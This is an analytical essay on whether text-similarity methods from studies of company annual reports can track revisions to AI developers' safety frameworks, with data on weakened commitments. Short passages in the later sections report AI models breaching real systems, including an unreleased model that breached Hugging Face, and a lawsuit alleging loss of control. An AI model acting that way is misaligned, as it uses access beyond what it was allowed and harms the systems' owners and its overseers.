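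S&P Global, which sells financial data, published its own test in *U.S. Filings* (Zhao, 2021). The study sorted companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, into fifths by text similarity each month from January 2008 to December 2020. The fifth with the most similar MD&As outperformed the fifth with the least similar by 4.18% a year. For risk factors, the gap was 5.26%. Both figures are calculated with every company weighted equally and are adjusted for the market, company size, value and momentum.

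These results are only partly a new test, because seven of the thirteen years overlap with "Lazy Prices". S&P also sells the machine-readable filings that Zhao used, so it has a commercial interest in a strong result.

In Zhao's test, the gap was about 35 basis points a month for the MD&A and 44 for risk factors. In "Lazy Prices", the equal-weighted gap was 11 to 22 basis points for the MD&A and up to 188 for risk factors. Risk factors still had the larger gap in Zhao's test, but by only 9 basis points, which adds to the suspicion that the 188 was partly luck.

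Zhao weighted words by tf-idf, with just the two filings as the collection. The usual formula would give every shared word a weight of zero, so Zhao used a different one:

weight = term frequency × (ln((N + 1) / (df + 1)) + 1)

With two filings, the part in brackets is 1 for a word that appears in both and about 1.41 for a word that appears in only one. New and deleted words therefore lower the similarity more than they would with plain counts.

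Some of the gap came from differences between industries. After adjusting for eight known patterns in share returns, Zhao found gaps of 4.00% for the MD&A and 4.88% for risk factors. Comparing companies only with others in their sector reduced these to 2.86% and 3.92%.

Trading costs could take a large part of what remains. Suppose an investor buys $100 of the most similar filers, shorts $100 of the least similar, and replaces half of each group every quarter. Each replacement requires a sale and a purchase, so the investor trades $800 of shares a year. If trading costs 0.25% of the amount traded, the investor pays $2 a year, or about half of the original $4.18 gap, before any fee for borrowing shares.

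### Reports from other countries

*When Firms Open Up* also covers more than 300,000 annual reports from over 18,000 companies in about 30 countries outside the United States. Most of these reports are custom-designed PDF files with no fixed order of topics. Companies occasionally rephrase the text when they redesign the reports, which lowers word-based similarity without adding new information.

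Outside the United States, the word-count cosine gave an alpha of 29 basis points a month (t = 2.17), while a measure based on the meaning of sentences gave 71 (t = 4.95). For reports written in languages other than English, the word-count result was reversed, and companies with more similar reports did worse by 21 or 25 basis points (the paper gives both figures).

The researchers had to estimate when many of the foreign reports came out. If they dated a report too early, their portfolio would have been based on news investors did not yet have. Waiting up to three more months before buying made little difference, so dating errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

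The meaning-based measure gave an alpha of 74 basis points in developed markets and a statistically insignificant 46 in emerging markets. The alpha also tended to be larger in countries with stricter securities regulation, as we would expect if the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose bad news. But this difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for more factors.

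### Measuring meaning instead of words

An embedding is a list of numbers that a program learns for a word, sentence or document, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Researchers can compare two embeddings with the same cosine formula they use for word counts.

In *Neural network embeddings on corporate annual filings for portfolio selection*, Adosoglou, Lombardo and Pardalos (2021) applied this idea to 10-Ks from 1998 to 2018. Their best results came from a version of Doc2Vec, a program that predicts each word in a report from the words near it and a list of numbers for the whole report, then adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction. Words used in similar contexts, such as "profit" and "sales", end up with similar embeddings.

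One portfolio held shares for a year in companies whose consecutive reports had a similarity above 0.95. Its five-factor alpha was 7.45% a year with equal weights (t = 2.69) and 5.87% with value weights, which was not significant. A portfolio chosen by word counts had no significant alpha under either weighting.

This is weaker evidence for embeddings than it looks:

- The 0.95 cut-off selected about 60 companies a year with Doc2Vec and 190 with word counts, so the portfolios differed in breadth as well as in method.
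- The regressions used only 20 annual returns to estimate the alpha and five factor exposures.
- The headline result comes from the best of three embedding methods. Averaging the embeddings of individual words produced no significant alpha.
- The program learned from all the years together, so the portfolio for 1999 relied partly on reports that companies had not yet written.

*Textual Changes in 10-Ks and Stock Price Crash Risk* (2023) applies Doc2Vec to 31,195 annual observations from 1994 to 2018. Companies that changed their reports more had a higher risk of a sudden, large fall in their share price the following year. The effect was small, as a rise of one standard deviation in similarity went with a fall in crash risk of 1.8% of a standard deviation. Prices did not react when the reports came out, but they did over the next four months, which fits the argument that investors overlook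 changes at first.

Doc2Vec reduces a whole report to one list of numbers. *When Firms Open Up* instead compares sentences, using a measure called simBERT. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding. The program then finds the most similar sentence anywhere in last year's report and averages these best matches:

simBERT = (1/n) × Σ (highest cosine between new sentence i and any old sentence)

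Here n is the number of sentences in the new report. For US annual reports, sorting companies by simBERT raised the alpha from 23 to 41 basis points a month, and the difference was significant at the 5% level.

The paper illustrates the method with a sentence adapted from the 2020 annual report of Anglo American, a mining company: "Lockdowns in certain countries put additional pressure on our mining operations." It compares this with two alternatives:

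- Paraphrase: "Shutdowns in specific countries were a challenge for our mining operations."
- Reversal: "Lockdowns in certain countries did not put additional pressure on our mining operations."

The cosine and embedding scores below come from the paper, and the rows for Jaccard similarity and the share of words changed follow from their formulas.

| Measure | Paraphrase | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
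| Word-count cosine | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Share of words changed | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Sentence embedding | 0.83 | 0.70 |

All three word-based measures show a larger change for the paraphrase than for the reversal, although only the reversal changes the meaning. The sentence embedding correctly shows a larger change for the reversal. Flagging every sentence that scores below 0.75, a threshold the paper uses elsewhere, will catch the reversal but not the paraphrase.

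The margin is narrow, though, and other reversals could score above 0.75 because a sentence and its opposite are about the same subject. A single reversal also has little effect on the average. In a report of 1,000 otherwise unchanged sentences, this one would lower simBERT by only 0.0003 (0.30 / 1,000).

Deletions do not lower simBERT. If a company removes a paragraph and changes nothing else, every remaining sentence has an exact match, so the score is 1. The researchers consider this an advantage because a deletion adds no new information. But investors would want to know if a company stopped stating that it has enough cash for the coming year.

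### Giving both versions to a language model

A language model can also compare an old passage with its replacement and describe the difference in words. Given the mining sentences, it should report that the paraphrase makes nearly the same claim and that "did not" reverses the claim. It could also point out a deleted promise if given both versions. The program has to align the passages correctly first, because a model given two unrelated paragraphs may report a change the company never made.

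Researchers have only begun to test this on filings. *From Text to Alpha*, a 2026 conference paper, combines the two techniques, using a language model to extract the passages about a company's performance metrics and embeddings to measure how far the company has moved away from the metrics it used to emphasize. For example, a retailer that used to highlight sales per store might switch to total sales when its older stores start losing customers. A similarity score for the whole report could easily miss that switch.

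Offutt and Xie (2025), writing in the *Journal of High School Science*, used GPT-4o to look for changes in how companies describe litigation in paired filings, and suggest that these changes can help predict returns. They compared their strategy with a portfolio that reversed every trade, but any strategy that makes money before costs will outperform its reverse.

Testing a language model on old filings is also difficult because its training data may cover what happened afterward. A model trained on text up to 2023 may have learned from later news that a company failed in 2019. That information, which an investor in 2018 did not have, may lead it to pick out the change in the company's 2018 report that pointed to the failure. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing the model only on filings published after its training data ends, but this leaves them with few years of returns.

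### Changes that are not news

Even a perfect measure of textual change would pick up changes that reveal little about a company's prospects. These changes have several causes, and each cause needs its own control.

New disclosure rules make many companies add text at the same time. "Lazy Prices" used cut-offs from earlier reports, so a new rule could push more than a fifth of companies into the group of changers. Ranking companies only against others in the same year removes the change they share. A rule may also affect some industries more than others, as a new standard on valuing loans would affect banks more than retailers. Comparing companies within the same industry and year helps correct for this.

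**Mergers** change the business, so the new text is accurate, but investors usually already know about the deal. Researchers can exclude companies that have recently merged. "Lazy Prices" did this in one test, which weakened some of its results.

A new law firm's template can change the wording of the whole report while the facts stay the same. Embeddings should help because they give paraphrases high similarity scores. A researcher could also repeat the test without the years in which a company changed its lawyers, auditor or finance chief, though this could remove real news too.

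Moving text between sections makes both sections look heavily revised. The word-count cosine for the whole report stays the same, so a large change in one section with almost none overall suggests that the company moved text. simBERT also finds moved text, because it searches all of last year's report for the closest match to each sentence.

**Parsing errors** can look like rewrites. *Utilizing Pre-trained and Large Language Models for 10-K Items Segmentation* (2025) stresses that studies of individual sections often depend on splitting the report accurately, and explores using language models to do so. A simpler check is to look at scores over several years. If a program loses half of the MD&A only in 2004, the score will be low that year, when the text disappears, and again in 2005, when it returns. A real rewrite usually produces one low score, because the company keeps the new text the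 following year. Comparing the 2003 and 2005 reports directly would show which had happened. Researchers can also exclude suspiciously short documents. *When Firms Open Up* leaves out reports with fewer than 100 sentences.

### How much depends on the measure and the period

Whether a section appears to predict returns can depend on how change is measured. Gan and Qiu (2021), in *The information content of 10-K file size change*, studied US companies from 1994 to 2014, almost the same years as "Lazy Prices". Companies whose 10-K files had grown the most went on to have lower returns, while shrinking files did not predict returns. Growth in the MD&A's word count also preceded lower returns. Changes in the word count of the risk factors did not predict returns, although the risk factors had produced the largest gap in returns in "Lazy Prices".

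Both results can be right, because replacing one warning with another of the same length lowers the similarity but leaves the word count unchanged. Gan and Qiu think managers lengthen reports to bury bad news. They found that the effect of file size persisted even when investors were paying close attention, which makes it less likely that the whole explanation is that investors miss long new lists of risks.

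The direction of the original finding holds up fairly well in American reports. Larger changes or growing reports are followed by worse returns, whether researchers use word counts, embeddings or file size. The size of the difference in returns is much less certain. In *When Firms Open Up*, changing only the measure nearly doubled the US alpha and more than doubled the foreign one.

There is little evidence on what happened after "Lazy Prices" was published in a journal in 2020, because Zhao's data end that year and the data in *When Firms Open Up* end in 2021.

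Sun, of a trading group at the University of California, San Diego, backtested a portfolio from January 2020 to June 2026. Each month it held the 25 companies whose reports were most similar from year to year, out of the 100 most heavily traded US shares. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, was 0.558, against 0.533 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A Sharpe ratio measured over this period has a standard error of about 0.4. The error in the difference is smaller because the portfolio and the fund tend to move together, but a lead of 0.025 is still weak evidence that the portfolio does better.

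The backtest also set each share's weight using its past returns and volatility, so the result did not depend on similarity alone. When Sun varied the number of shares and the length of the return history, only 9 of 25 combinations beat the fund. The portfolio never shorted the companies that had changed their reports most, and in "Lazy Prices" those companies' underperformance lasted longer than the non-changers' advantage. It is therefore still unclear whether the gap between the two groups has persisted since investors learned about it.

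## Whether the reasoning carries over to AI safety frameworks

A researcher can score two versions of an AI developer's safety framework as easily as two annual reports, but a low score may not mean anything. The interpretation of low scores in "Lazy Prices" assumes that companies repeat themselves by default, that new wording has some downside for them, that drafters know more than readers, and that readers don't compare the versions. It also depends on share prices, which researchers can use to check whether a changed report preceded bad news.

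### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's public statement of how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Twelve developers have published one, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects every public version. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

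Most frameworks combine three elements. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. Evaluations test whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer promises safeguards such as tighter security or a delayed release.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. It also promises to publish a Risk Report with its evaluation results every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment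 is adequate.

A 10-K mostly describes a business, whereas an AI safety framework consists mostly of the developer's promises about what it will do, so leaving old text in place means something different in each.

### How often developers revise them

Anthropic published nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026:

| Version | Effective date | Days since previous version | Anthropic's account of the changes |
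|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Itemized changelog |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Itemized changelog |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Redline |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Blog post |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Redline |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Redline |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Redline |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Redline |

Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion, for five of its policy's eight revisions. (Zhu's text counts seven revisions, but the accompanying list has eight.) Version 3.0, which has no redline, was a complete rewrite. In a blog post, Anthropic attributed the rewrite to more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). Four smaller revisions followed within 134 days.

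Version 3.4 is the newest in Zhu's collection. Anthropic keeps its detailed safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it revises on a different schedule. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic removed a completed goal on 19 October 2026. Anthropic's plans can therefore change while the RSP stays the same.

OpenAI has revised its framework far less often. It published a "Beta" version on 18 December 2023 and a second version on 15 April 2025, almost 16 months later. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the document, much of which still dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September it was still using the existing framework to assess its new model, Astra, according to its *Path to Astra*. It doesn't seem to have published a replacement by early November,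 when the newest posts on its *Safety* page were about other subjects.

Google DeepMind has revised its framework more regularly. It published the first version in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, at intervals of seven to nine months. Five of the twelve developers, including Amazon and NVIDIA, have published only one version.

### The law on revisions

Two sets of rules already cover these revisions. Zhu summarizes them as follows:

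- **California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. If a large developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification".
- **The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice** applies to developers that have signed it. They must assess their framework at least every 12 months and accompany each update with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. They must also send the update within five business days to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the code.

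New York's RAISE Act, another law on large AI developers, takes effect in January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the revisions described here.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a redline, a copy with the changes marked. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a clean copy of the new text and a few paragraphs of reasons. US companies don't have to mark new sentences in their reports either.

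Anthropic may meet these duties through a document other than the RSP. In a footnote to version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Zhu found that the main one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, had gone through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. It has a changelog, but Anthropic had removed the first three versions from the portal that hosts it, so readers could not check the changelog against the old text. The SEC, by contrast, keeps companies' old filings on EDGAR.

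### Revision dates that developers choose

The premise that repetition is the default only partly applies to AI safety frameworks. A company has to file a 10-K every year, even if nothing has happened, so a quiet year produces a high similarity score.

Developers mostly decide for themselves when to publish a new version, usually because they want to change something. A year without a new version leaves no second document to compare. OpenAI kept its Beta framework unchanged for almost 16 months, but that period produces no similarity score. Scoring only consecutive versions therefore leaves out most of the evidence of repetition.

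A researcher could recover some of it by comparing the versions in force on a fixed date each year, such as 1 January:

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | Beta | Beta | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | – | 1.0 | 3.0 |

OpenAI now gets a similarity of 1 for 2024 to 2025, as a company with an unchanged 10-K would. But this method leaves only five comparisons for the three developers. It also merges separate revisions, so Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and the four smaller revisions that followed would count as one change on 1 January 2027.

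The EU code's yearly assessment could eventually make revisions more regular, although a developer can assess its framework and leave it unchanged. Microsoft has already changed its schedule for discussing improvements from every six months to at least every twelve, citing "regulatory obligations" in its changelog.

When developers revise a framework, they sometimes keep nearly all of it. Zhu found that 56 of the 60 commitments in version 3.0 of the RSP carried over to 3.1 without a material change. That revision resembles a typical year-over-year change in a 10-K, but the move from 2.2 to 3.0 doesn't. Anthropic also calls the RSP a "living document" that it will continually update, so a change to it is less surprising than a change to a 10-K that has stayed the same for eight years.

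### The cost of new wording

Changing the wording of a framework takes some effort. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. This process is comparable to the approval that a 10-K needs from lawyers, accountants and senior officers.

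The process can't be very burdensome, though, because Anthropic completed it four times between April and July 2026. Anthropic described the first of these revisions, version 3.1, as mostly clarification. That revision also included small style edits, which few drafters of a 10-K would think worth another round of approval. A change in the RSP therefore doesn't show that somebody had an important reason to make it.

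An outdated warning in a 10-K may still protect the company in court, whereas an AI developer that repeats an old promise in its safety framework has to keep it.

Anthropic's first revision illustrates the difference. In October 2024 the company reviewed how well it had followed the original RSP and reported on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) that it had fallen short in a few places. For example, it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said was to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It also replaced a requirement for a specific safety margin, after the company found that some of its evaluations had not been designed to establish one.

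Both changes may well have been sensible. But a developer has a reason to rewrite a promise that proves difficult to keep, whereas a company usually has a reason to leave an outdated warning in its filing. The premise that changing old wording has drawbacks therefore holds in part for frameworks, but keeping the old wording can have drawbacks too.

A developer covered by SB 53 must justify any material change to its safety framework, which discourages casual revisions. But any developer that publishes a precise commitment gives officials, employees and journalists something to check, which encourages vaguer wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) introduced the RSP as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 introduces it as a "voluntary framework".

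Developers are under less pressure to add bad news than companies filing a 10-K, which affects how we should read a low similarity score. They may change a framework because a model is close to a threshold, because a promise was impractical or because a sentence was ambiguous. Any of these changes would produce a low score if it were large enough, and the reader could not tell from the score which reason applied.

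### What drafters know

The third premise, that drafters know something readers don't, holds well. Developers test models months before the public can use them, and they see the results of internal evaluations, security incidents and plans for future training. Most of their own staff may not know all of this either. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has promised to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance. It said that some information could be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share more widely.

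A revision to a safety framework may reflect information outsiders don't have. For example, a developer might learn in March that its next model will probably cross a threshold for cyberattacks, then redefine that threshold in April. Readers would see the new definition long before they could test the model.

Published examples are less clear because developers also disclose this kind of information elsewhere. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its safety framework, which reworded its AI research threshold. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, since a complete rewrite probably took much longer than two weeks. Readers also didn't need the new text to learn about the difficulty, because Anthropic had already described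 it when it released earlier models.

OpenAI's announcement is a similar case. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its framework after Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI disclosed this before it published any new text, so someone who waited to compare the two versions of the framework would have learned of the problem months late.

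Some revisions reveal no private information about the developer. Anthropic made two of the changes in version 3.1 because readers had pointed out unclear language in version 3.0. The original threshold for AI research referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast or that individual researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. Feedback from readers rarely leads to changes in a 10-K.

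### Readers who do compare

"Lazy Prices" depends on the premise that investors overlook changes, and the download records make this plausible for 10-Ks. It is much less plausible that readers overlook changes in AI safety frameworks, and the premise does not hold in general.

Only twelve developers have frameworks to follow, and the frameworks are short enough to read. Version 3.4 of the RSP has 21 pages, including its changelog. Anyone can mark up the differences between two versions with a word processor, and Anthropic has already done so for five revisions. Readers commented on version 3.0 within 37 days, early enough for Anthropic to revise the text in version 3.1.

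Some readers compare versions systematically. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs AI Policy Watchtower, a service that logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including edits the companies did not announce. Investors in thousands of small companies have no comparable public list of unannounced changes to 10-Ks.

Readers can still miss individual changes. xAI has revised its framework four times without explaining any of the revisions. Anthropic explained version 3.0, its largest revision, at length but did not publish a redline. Zhu found that even when developers explained a revision, most material changes could not be fully identified from the explanation. A reader who relies on a changelog may therefore know that a threshold changed without knowing how.

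Developers can also change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling or punctuation, but Meta's replacement of a file in March 2025 made two material changes. Readers could detect these only if somebody had saved the earlier file, as the Internet Archive did.

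Even people who read closely may not act on what they learn. In the stock market, investors who notice bad news can sell, and their selling moves the price. A reader who notices that a developer has weakened a safety promise can write about it or complain to the developer, but neither response produces a number that researchers can compare with a similarity score.

### The missing outcome

The last premise fails too, because frameworks have no equivalent of a share return. Returns suit "Lazy Prices" because every listed company has one every month, they are all measured the same way, and the people who write the filings don't define them.

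Share prices are of little use here. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they published the second versions of their frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon are publicly traded, but a change in a safety framework would affect their share prices very little compared with their quarterly results.

Serious safety incidents would be a more relevant outcome, but they are rare, and outsiders often depend on developers to disclose them. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI revealed in the summer of 2026 that one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic later said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. If developers look for incidents mainly after a competitor reports one, the number of known incidents partly measures how hard they looked, and a careful developer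 could appear more dangerous than one that never checked.

Another possible outcome is whether a developer's model later crosses one of the developer's thresholds. But a revision can move the threshold, so the outcome depends partly on the revision itself. Suppose a developer raises a threshold in March, and a model that would have crossed the old one in June does not cross the new one until December. The revision then seems to have preceded six months of good news, although the model's abilities are the same under either threshold.

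In version 3.4, for example, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider AI research dramatically accelerated if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic argued that such a trend might well continue without speeding up, but the definition still determines whether the company will report that it has crossed the threshold.

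Compliance has the same weakness. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. A looser rule is easier to follow, so a revision that weakens several commitments could lead to a better review. For instance, after Anthropic extended its evaluation interval from three months to six, running three days past the three-month mark no longer counted as a failure.

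Lawsuits are more independent because the developer doesn't decide whether to bring them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

Even if they are true, a similarity score would have given no warning. OpenAI had last issued a new version of its framework in April 2025, more than a year before the breach. It had since replaced the file only once, to correct typographical errors and remove a duplicated passage, so the text had barely changed. OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework after the breach, although it maintained that its new safety measures were not solely a response to the breach. A nearly unchanged document therefore preceded the bad news,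 the reverse of the pattern in "Lazy Prices". This is only one case and cannot establish a rule, but there are few others to weigh against it.

### Nineteen pairs of versions

Even a perfect outcome measure would leave researchers with very little data. "Lazy Prices" scored 327,130 pairs of reports. Zhu's corpus contains 19 consecutive pairs of labelled versions from seven developers:

| Developer | Pairs |
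|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 |
| xAI | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1 |
| Meta | 1 |
| Microsoft | 1 |
| Naver | 1 |

Sorting the 19 pairs into fifths, as "Lazy Prices" did, would put three or four in each group. Suppose a researcher divides them into two groups instead, and serious incidents follow 5 of the 10 largest revisions and 2 of the other 9. The rates would be 50% and 22%, but if incidents had nothing to do with revisions, a difference at least this unlikely would still arise by chance about 35% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The difference would be statistically significant only if it were extreme, such as 7 of 10 against 1 of 9.

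That calculation is also too generous because it treats the pairs as independent. Eight of them come from Anthropic, where largely the same people probably worked on several of the revisions. One of xAI's pairs consists of two drafts published ten days apart. A single habit at either company could look like a pattern across the whole corpus.

Collecting more documents won't solve this, since the corpus already aims to include every public version. Revisions are becoming more frequent, completing one pair in 2024, eight in 2025 and ten by early July 2026. But even at 20 pairs a year, it would take about nine years to reach 200.

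Safety frameworks also vary more than 10-Ks do, because SEC rules give every 10-K the same order of topics, while each developer chooses its own outline, length and terms. A cosine similarity of 0.95 might be low for Anthropic's small revisions but high for a developer that rewrites its framework each time. Each developer has published too few versions to establish what is normal for it.

One advantage of having only 19 pairs of frameworks is that one person can read them all, identify each changed commitment and judge whether it became stronger or weaker. Researchers need a score to summarize the 327,130 pairs of company reports because nobody can read that many.

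## What a similarity score would show and miss in framework revisions

Zhu has read 12 of the 19 pairs this way, following each commitment from one version to the next. We can compare similarity scores with the results. Zhu reports no word-similarity scores, so the scores below for whole frameworks are predictions. Anyone could test them, because Zhu has released the text of the frameworks.

### Coding 710 commitments

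Zhu's unit of analysis is the commitment, which is any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". A description of current practice, such as "we test every model", counts as a full commitment because a reader would take it as a standing rule. Definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests don't count.

For each commitment, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the next version. The developer might have kept the commitment, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it, or moved it to another document or to a section of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted a commitment as an addition if the earlier version had no counterpart.

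A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strongly it binds the developer, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, and so is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including", but rewording a promise without changing its strength is not.

Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn from the developer's own account of the revision that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Some accounts named only the subject of the change. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it discussed improvements to its framework, without saying that it would discuss them less often. Zhu calls such a change "partially announced", and uses "silent" for a change that the account doesn't identify at all.

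For eight of the 12 pairs, the developer gave an account of the changes. These eight pairs contained 392 material changes, and the accounts did not fully identify 252 of them (64%). Of those 252, 134 were partially announced and 118 were silent. A more lenient count that includes only the silent changes gives a rate of 30%. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of single commitments, the two rates fell to 49% and 20%.

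Across all 12 pairs, developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments that they materially changed, or 75%. (The rows of Zhu's table add up to 307.) That share falls to about 48% of all material changes if we include the 173 commitments that developers added. A developer that adds five commitments and weakens three has changed its framework less one-sidedly than the 75% suggests, although a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one.

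The 75% also includes 54 commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which Zhu's rules classify as weakened. Without them, the share is 70%. If all of them counted as strengthened, it would be about 58%, so weakening would still be more common.

Developers failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading the rates were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. So developers seem to mention the subject about equally often in both cases, but they are less likely to say plainly that a commitment has become weaker than that it has become stronger.

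### How reliable the coding is

The study is a preprint. Its only author, Zhu, wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputed cases. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first round of coding, although two of the 12 pairs come from Anthropic's policy. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 coded commitments individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Claude then repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined all 249 commitments on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes.

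No human other than Zhu has coded the passages. Two other versions of Claude coded a sample of 50, and Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and on what had happened to the commitment, but only about 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Related models can make the same mistakes, so high agreement among them doesn't prove that the codes are right.

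The finding that most changes weaken commitments is therefore firmer than the findings about disclosure. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% in the re-examination, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

The 64% also excludes xAI's four unexplained revisions and Anthropic's five redlined ones. There is no similar study of other corporate policies, so we don't know whether 64% is unusually high.

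### Unchanged commitments and similar words

Zhu's counts also allow us to calculate how many commitments survived each revision without a material change. If n is the number of commitments in the earlier version, W the number weakened, removed or relocated, and S the number strengthened, then

unchanged share = (n − W − S) / n

The last two columns below come from this arithmetic, not from Zhu.

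| Revision | Earlier commitments | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Unchanged | Unchanged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 16 | 22% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 9 | 13% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 9 | 22% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 9 | 27% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 23 | 59% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 25 | 51% |
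| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 27 | 68% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 41 | 98% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 15 | 36% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 39 | 91% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 14 | 29% |

Naver's figure is the least reliable, because Zhu had to compare its new framework with an English summary page of the old one.

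These shares can differ greatly from a word similarity score. Suppose a framework of 8,000 words contains 40 commitments and uses "will" 60 times and "may" 20 times. The developer then changes "will" to "may" in every commitment, so "will" appears 20 times and "may" 60 times. Only 40 of the 8,000 words have changed, but every commitment is weaker, so the unchanged share is 0%.

The sum of squared word counts, S in the cosine formula, might be about 640,000 for a document of this length. It stays the same after the change, because the two words have merely exchanged their counts. The cosine is then

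(S − 60² − 20² + 2 × 60 × 20) / S = (640,000 − 1,600) / 640,000 = 0.9975

A developer could also reword every commitment without changing its strength. The unchanged share would then be 100%, but the cosine similarity would fall, perhaps a long way if the drafters replaced much of the vocabulary.

The unchanged share also gives every commitment equal weight, so a promise to fix a web page counts as much as a promise to stop training a dangerous model. It doesn't show whether the changes strengthened or weakened commitments, either. DeepMind left 59% of its commitments unchanged in version 3.1 and Meta left 51% unchanged in its revision, and both strengthened more commitments than they weakened. A developer that weakened every commitment it changed could have the same unchanged share.

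Cosine similarity and the share of unchanged text will probably agree best when a developer changes little. xAI's two drafts from February 2025 should have a cosine close to 1, as should its August and December versions if it kept the surrounding text. For larger revisions, cosine scores based on plain word counts will probably be far higher than the unchanged shares, because any two frameworks on the same subject use "the", "model" and "risk" at similar rates.

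### Small edits to important words

A whole-document score would miss, for example, the change Anthropic made between versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its policy. The policy's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. In version 2.1, a footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the standard must protect against. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

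Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer has to protect against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

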